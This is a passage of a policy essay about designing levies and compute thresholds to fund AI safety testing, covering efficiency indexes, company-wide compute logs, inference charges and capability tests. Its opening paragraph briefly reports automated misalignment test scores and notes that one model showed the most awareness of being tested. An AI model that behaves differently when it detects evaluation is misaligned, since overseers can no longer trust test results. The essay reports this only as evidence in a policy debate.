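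Kaplan's last concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with very intensive RL, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much stronger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan considers this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable showed the most awareness that it was being tested. A levy would create a weaker incentive of the same kind, since developers could always pay and keep pretraining. But the incentive could become considerable if an effective-compute charge soon approached the full cost of a run.

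### Measuring the factor fairly

Most of these problems arise when a levy uses each model's own factor. A regulator would need confidential records of the compute, data and methods behind many models just to fit the baseline curve. Any developer could then dispute the curve, the choice of tests or the measured loss, and many probably would, because a 1% difference would be worth millions of dollars.

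An annual industry index avoids most of that. Experts would argue about one number a year, before any bills went out. Tax authorities similarly adjust income brackets for inflation without calculating a separate rate for each taxpayer. Developers would also know the threshold before they began training, whereas a model's own factor is available only afterward.

The index could use public data, since Meta, DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI publish enough about their open models for outsiders to estimate the compute. But if the leading closed laboratories are a year ahead in efficiency, an index based on open models would understate their factor threefold, making the threshold three times too high for them. Confidential reports from those laboratories could correct this, though the public would be less able to check the index.

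Variation between tasks is harder to eliminate. An index weighted towards coding could fall quickly while the compute needed for dangerous biological knowledge hardly changed. The weights should therefore reflect the abilities that evaluators intend to test, as Anthropic planned for its own measure. The index would still be only an average, which is acceptable for deciding roughly which models to cover but a much weaker basis for charging one company nine times as much as another.

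An industry index also doesn't account for a developer that is far more efficient than its competitors. At a threefold gain each year, the indexed threshold would take almost four years from the baseline to fall to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the size of Magic's larger run. Measuring Magic's own efficiency factor would cover the model immediately, but the levy would far exceed the cost of training. The run cost about $4 million, and Magic estimates that DeepSeek's methods would have needed more than $100 million, which would make Magic's methods at least 25 times as efficient as DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's are nine times as efficient as the baseline, Magic's run would count as 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP and the levy would be $36 million, nine times what the run cost.

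Critics could reasonably call that a tax on good engineering. In its defence, a rival that used DeepSeek's methods to build an equally capable model would also owe $36 million, so Magic would keep its whole $96 million advantage in training costs. Both models would need the same tests. But a small company may not have $36 million, and might move abroad or abandon the model.

The legislature could use Magic's effective compute only to decide whether the model is covered, and charge Magic for the compute it physically used. Magic would then owe $160,000, and evaluators would have a right to test the model. The regulator would first have to discover that the model came from a $4 million training run, which Magic announced in this case.

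## Lower thresholds, company-wide compute and capability tests

A developer as efficient as Magic can escape a levy based on almost any count of its own operations, and regulators don't have the data to measure each developer's efficiency. A legislature could instead keep the current way of counting a single model's compute and lower the threshold, charge a company for all its computing, or use compute only to choose which models to test.

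### Anthropic's proposal to start at 10^25 FLOP

When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point, according to IT之家. In June 2026 it proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a policy framework (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would cover developers of models that take more than this amount of compute to train, if the developers also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

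If the example levy started at 10^25 FLOP, the bills would match those under the indexed threshold after two years. The levy would cover the Opus 4 models and Composer 2.5, but not DeepSeek V4 Pro Base or Magic's larger run. A leading laboratory would also find the lower threshold harder to avoid. It can get under a 10^26 threshold by trimming a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and lose very little, but to get an Opus 4 model below 10^25 it would have to give up six-sevenths of the compute.

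David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. In October he attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, writing that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he added on 30 November that the threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models use, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones.

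The framework's size conditions largely address this concern. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP spends about $28 million on chip time, far below $1 billion a year. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the two conditions are likely to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

That answer applies to the bill only if the bill kept the size conditions, which it probably did. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called the bill a translation of the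 framework into legislative language. Cimino said the draft leaves out some things Anthropic wants, but the example he gave was the company's newer ideas about slowing AI development, not the size conditions.

Sacks's use of the word "eventually" is easier to defend. The $500 million threshold would rise with inflation but not with the AI industry's growth, so more companies would pass it each year. Cursor, for example, would come under the rules once its AI revenue exceeded that amount, because Composer 2.5 is already above 10^25 FLOP. But a company of that size could afford a $4 million levy, which is less than 1% of its revenue.

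His comparison with leading models now looks exaggerated, because McCandlish disclosed four days later that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. His argument about costs also applies better to paperwork than to a levy. A safety report may cost a small company almost as much as it costs a large one, but the example levy is about 7% of the cost of renting the compute for a training run, whoever trains the model.

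The size conditions protect start-ups but reduce coverage. A company with $100 million in revenue and a model that can break into corporate networks would owe nothing and need no independent evaluation. Revenue "from AI" is also hard to separate from other revenue at a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its products, although Google would presumably meet the spending condition anyway.

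Ord has suggested a lower threshold that applies only to models trained to reason at length. If 25 times as much inference can replace ten times as much training, as in the section on inference, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match an ordinary model trained with 10^26 on suitable tasks, which suggests roughly where to set the threshold. But nearly all leading models now reason at length, so this threshold would cover almost the same models as a general one at 10^25. It would also encourage developers to publish models without reasoning training and let others add it, which cost only about $14 in chip time in the s1 experiment.

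### Charging the company for all its compute

Anthropic's size conditions make coverage depend partly on the company, while Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would make it depend on the company alone. The law would cover a developer once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. Financial and insurance regulators already regulate at the company level, partly because risky products change faster than regulators can list them. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

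They argue that a threshold for models forces lawmakers to answer increasingly hard questions. Lawmakers must decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all of a model's inference counts as training if the model goes on learning from its users. Automated research raises the most awkward case. Suppose a covered model discovers a better design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. The law could cover the new model because a covered model helped invent it, but then somebody has to decide what happens if human researchers did half the work. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in New York but not in California.

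Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a trigger for regulation, not a levy. But a company's total compute would also make a simple levy base, because each operation would count once, whichever model it was used for. The company would pay the levy on compute used for unreleased teacher models, discarded rollouts and synthetic data, without anyone having to assign that compute to a particular model.

A regulator needs a record of that total to charge for it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) contains a design for one. Dean and Larsen intended it to help slow AI development, rather than to support levies, by verifying that companies had moved compute from making models more capable to other work.

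In their design, a company first logs every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. Jobs fall into four types: research and development, external inference for customers, internal inference for the company's own staff and systems, and monitoring. An inference entry gives the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. That last field would settle how to classify Cursor's practice of training Composer on customers' sessions. A research entry links to the code, the datasets and any further jobs the research job started, including those that AI agents launched.

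The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because newer chips do more work per hour. It uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else, and estimates how much compute sat idle. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms, making and filtering data, training stronger models and any internal inference that supports these. It also includes projects that improve both safety and capability.

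Next, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classified as something other than capabilities work. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even when companies have those reasons. Two of the loopholes that worry them most, using external compute and filing capabilities work under another label, can occur without anyone deliberately lying.

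At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 takes about 690,000 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, so the example levy's rate of $100,000 per 10^24 FLOP is about 14 cents per chip-hour. Suppose a company has the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for a full year, or 1.75 billion chip-hours, and divides those hours as in Dean and Larsen's example disclosure.

| Use of compute | Share | Levy at 14.4 cents an hour |
|---|---|---|
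| Capabilities research and development | 64% | $161 million |
| Serving customers | 19% | $48 million |
| Customer sessions that feed into training | 2% | $5 million |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | $10 million |
| Other research and development | 4% | $10 million |
| Idle chips | 7% | $18 million |
| Total | 100% | $252 million |

This could be the company from the section on capable models, which released one model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and four at 7 × 10^25. Training all five would have taken about a third of its capabilities compute. The per-model levy raised $30 million from it, while a levy on all its compute would raise more than eight times as much. A legislature that wanted only the original $30 million could cut the rate to about 1.7 cents an hour.

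Whether a 6% error matters depends on what the levy exempts. If it charges only for capabilities work, including customer sessions that feed into training, the company owes about $166 million. Mislabelling 6% of its total compute would save it $15 million, or 9% of the bill. If the levy charges every chip-hour at the same rate, labels don't affect the bill, and the company can cheat only by leaving chips out of the log. An auditor can check the log against purchase records and electricity bills, which is much easier than deciding what an experiment was for.

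A levy would also give companies less reason to mislabel chip-hours in the log than a slowdown would. Mislabelling a chip-hour saves 14 cents under the levy. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and a company that mislabelled a chip-hour would gain research time that it could not legally buy.

### What a charge on inference would tax

The uniform charge is easy to check, but it taxes ordinary use. In the example, the company pays $48 million for answering users' questions, and it would pay twice that if usage doubled, even if all the extra use were homework help. The attacker in the section on inference, who used a billion tokens trying to break into a bank, would add about $40 to the bill.

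The charge on misuse classifiers is worse because it would discourage monitoring, which makes little sense for a fund that exists to pay for safety testing. The company would pay $10 million for running the systems that catch attackers, and could reduce its bill by running fewer of them.

Charging for use has some merit as a way to raise money, because inference continues all year whether or not the company finishes a big training run. A flaw can also do more harm in a model that hundreds of millions of people use than in one that nobody uses. But the evaluators are mainly concerned with a few catastrophic uses, and the number of ordinary conversations is a poor guide to those. Exempting compute used for customer service and monitoring seems better, even though the auditor then has to check how compute is labeled.

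Charging for the inference of individual agents would be harder still. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that an agent's ability can depend as much on the software around a model as on the model itself. The company that runs the agent is often not the one that trained the model. A levy on developers would miss every firm that runs a downloaded model on its own chips, while a levy on whoever runs the agent would require the regulator to find thousands of small operators. Cloud companies can identify a customer who books a cluster for months of training, but agents send huge numbers of short requests, many of them generated by other programs. Monitoring each request also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

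Ansari nevertheless favours rules on inference, and finds that commercial technology is already in production for 15 of 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing them. That rating assumes a cooperative operator and users with limited skills. None of the 20 was adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. The privacy objection is weaker for a company-wide levy, because the tax collector needs only total chip-hours, not the content of conversations.

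### Compute as a filter before a capability test

Even a perfect compute log is weak evidence of what a company's models can do. In comments to a California policy group, LawAI called compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a promising complement. A levy could use compute to select which models to test, and the test results to determine which developers pay.

The European Union's AI Act already has part of this structure. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The EU can also designate smaller models directly, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Under a levy with the same rules, a developer whose run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP produced a mediocre model could escape a $2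 million charge, and a regulator could extend the levy to Magic's model if it proved dangerous.

Comparing a model with the best ones is the wrong test for this levy, though. A model that can take over a corporate network is just as dangerous after a rival releases a better one, but its developer could then argue for leaving the scheme.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to define frontier models by capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. CAISI would consult industry and update the definition regularly. Two equally capable models would then no longer face different rules just because one took more compute to train. CAISI would have to choose the tests and the passing score.

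It would also have to specify the test conditions. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a larger token budget increased the length of tasks leading models could complete from 2 hours to 14. If the definition covered models that can complete ten-hour tasks, the same model would be exempt when tested with the smaller budget and covered when tested with the larger one. A developer that stands to save $30 million from a low score has an obvious incentive to test with small budgets and poor agent software.

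Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that dangerous properties make a good trigger for regulation. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and one purpose of regulation is to gather the evidence that would settle this. A law that applies only after someone has demonstrated the danger comes too late to help find it. Dangerous properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. This is a strong argument against relying on a capability test alone, but a weaker one against a test that follows a compute filter, because the filter can give evaluators access before anyone knows what the model can do.

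Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with a text dated 22 July. The bill still uses compute to define a frontier model, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and RL. Large developers would have to assess whether each frontier model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the result would not change which models the law covers.

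Under the bill, an official at the Department of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and take advances in algorithms into account, but could only raise them. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 by a first review two years from now, and the official could not lower the threshold to keep it covered.

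The bill's size conditions also differ from Anthropic's. A "large" developer needs both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Under Anthropic's framework, either revenue or spending would be enough, but the amounts are much higher and must be reached in a single year. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over three years would meet only the bill's size conditions, while a laboratory with no product that spends $2 billion a year would meet only Anthropic's. Assessments by licensed outside organisations would apply only to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same three-year period.

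### Who pays for the first test

A capability test has to happen before anyone knows whether the developer owes the levy. Under a rebuttable presumption, the developer pays for the test because it has to prove that its model is weak. This works badly near the threshold. Long test runs cost $3 million (see the section on inference), so a developer that owed $1 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP would save money by paying the levy, even if its model was harmless. A company facing a $30 million levy could easily afford the test, but a model of that size would rarely pass as weak.

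Letting a developer choose its own tester creates a conflict of interest, and a levy based on test results makes it worse because the developer saves money when its model does badly. Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators through a common industry fund and assigning highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as this didn't affect the evaluators' independence.

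A levy could finance the common fund. The fund could pay for each model's first test out of the previous year's levy revenue, and the cost could be added to the developer's levy bill if the model turned out to be covered. The developer of a harmless model would pay nothing. The government would have to lend the fund its first year's budget, and the fund would need to limit how often a developer could demand a retest.

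### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the three remedies, assuming that a company-wide levy applies only above a high level of spending and that the capability test follows a compute filter at 10^25 FLOP.

| | 10^25 threshold with size conditions | Company-wide compute | Compute filter and capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models caught | Most from large developers, none from small ones | All from large users of compute, none from small ones | Most above the filter, and others if the regulator can designate them |
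| Small firms wrongly caught | Very few | Very few | Few, but some must sit a test |
| Stability of revenue | Depends on the timing of large runs | Steady | Depends on test results and appeals |
| Ease of checking | Needs each model's compute and the company's accounts | Easy for total chip-hours, hard for their purpose | Hard, because results vary with the method |

The timing of training runs can greatly affect a levy's annual revenue. If Anthropic has delayed its next large pretraining run until January 2027, as Nesov believes, a levy on individual models would raise $150 million less in one year and $150 million more in the next, while evaluators' salaries stayed the same. The delay would barely affect revenue from a company-wide levy, since the chips would probably do other work in the meantime.

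A legislature could combine remedies, using one rule to decide who pays and another to decide how much. For example, it could use the 10^25 threshold and a capability test to decide which developers to cover, then charge them for their capabilities compute across the whole company. This would provide the steadiest revenue and the best coverage, but it would need an audited log and an agreed set of tests, and neither exists yet.

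Small, efficient developers would still be hard to find under any of these rules. The fund could find some of them by testing models below the filter. A basic set of cybersecurity tests costs about $5,000, so the fund could screen 200 models a year for $1 million, which equals the levy on a single model at 10^25 FLOP. Evaluators can download and test DeepSeek's models. For a closed model like Magic's, they would need a legal right of access that applies even when the developer owes no levy.
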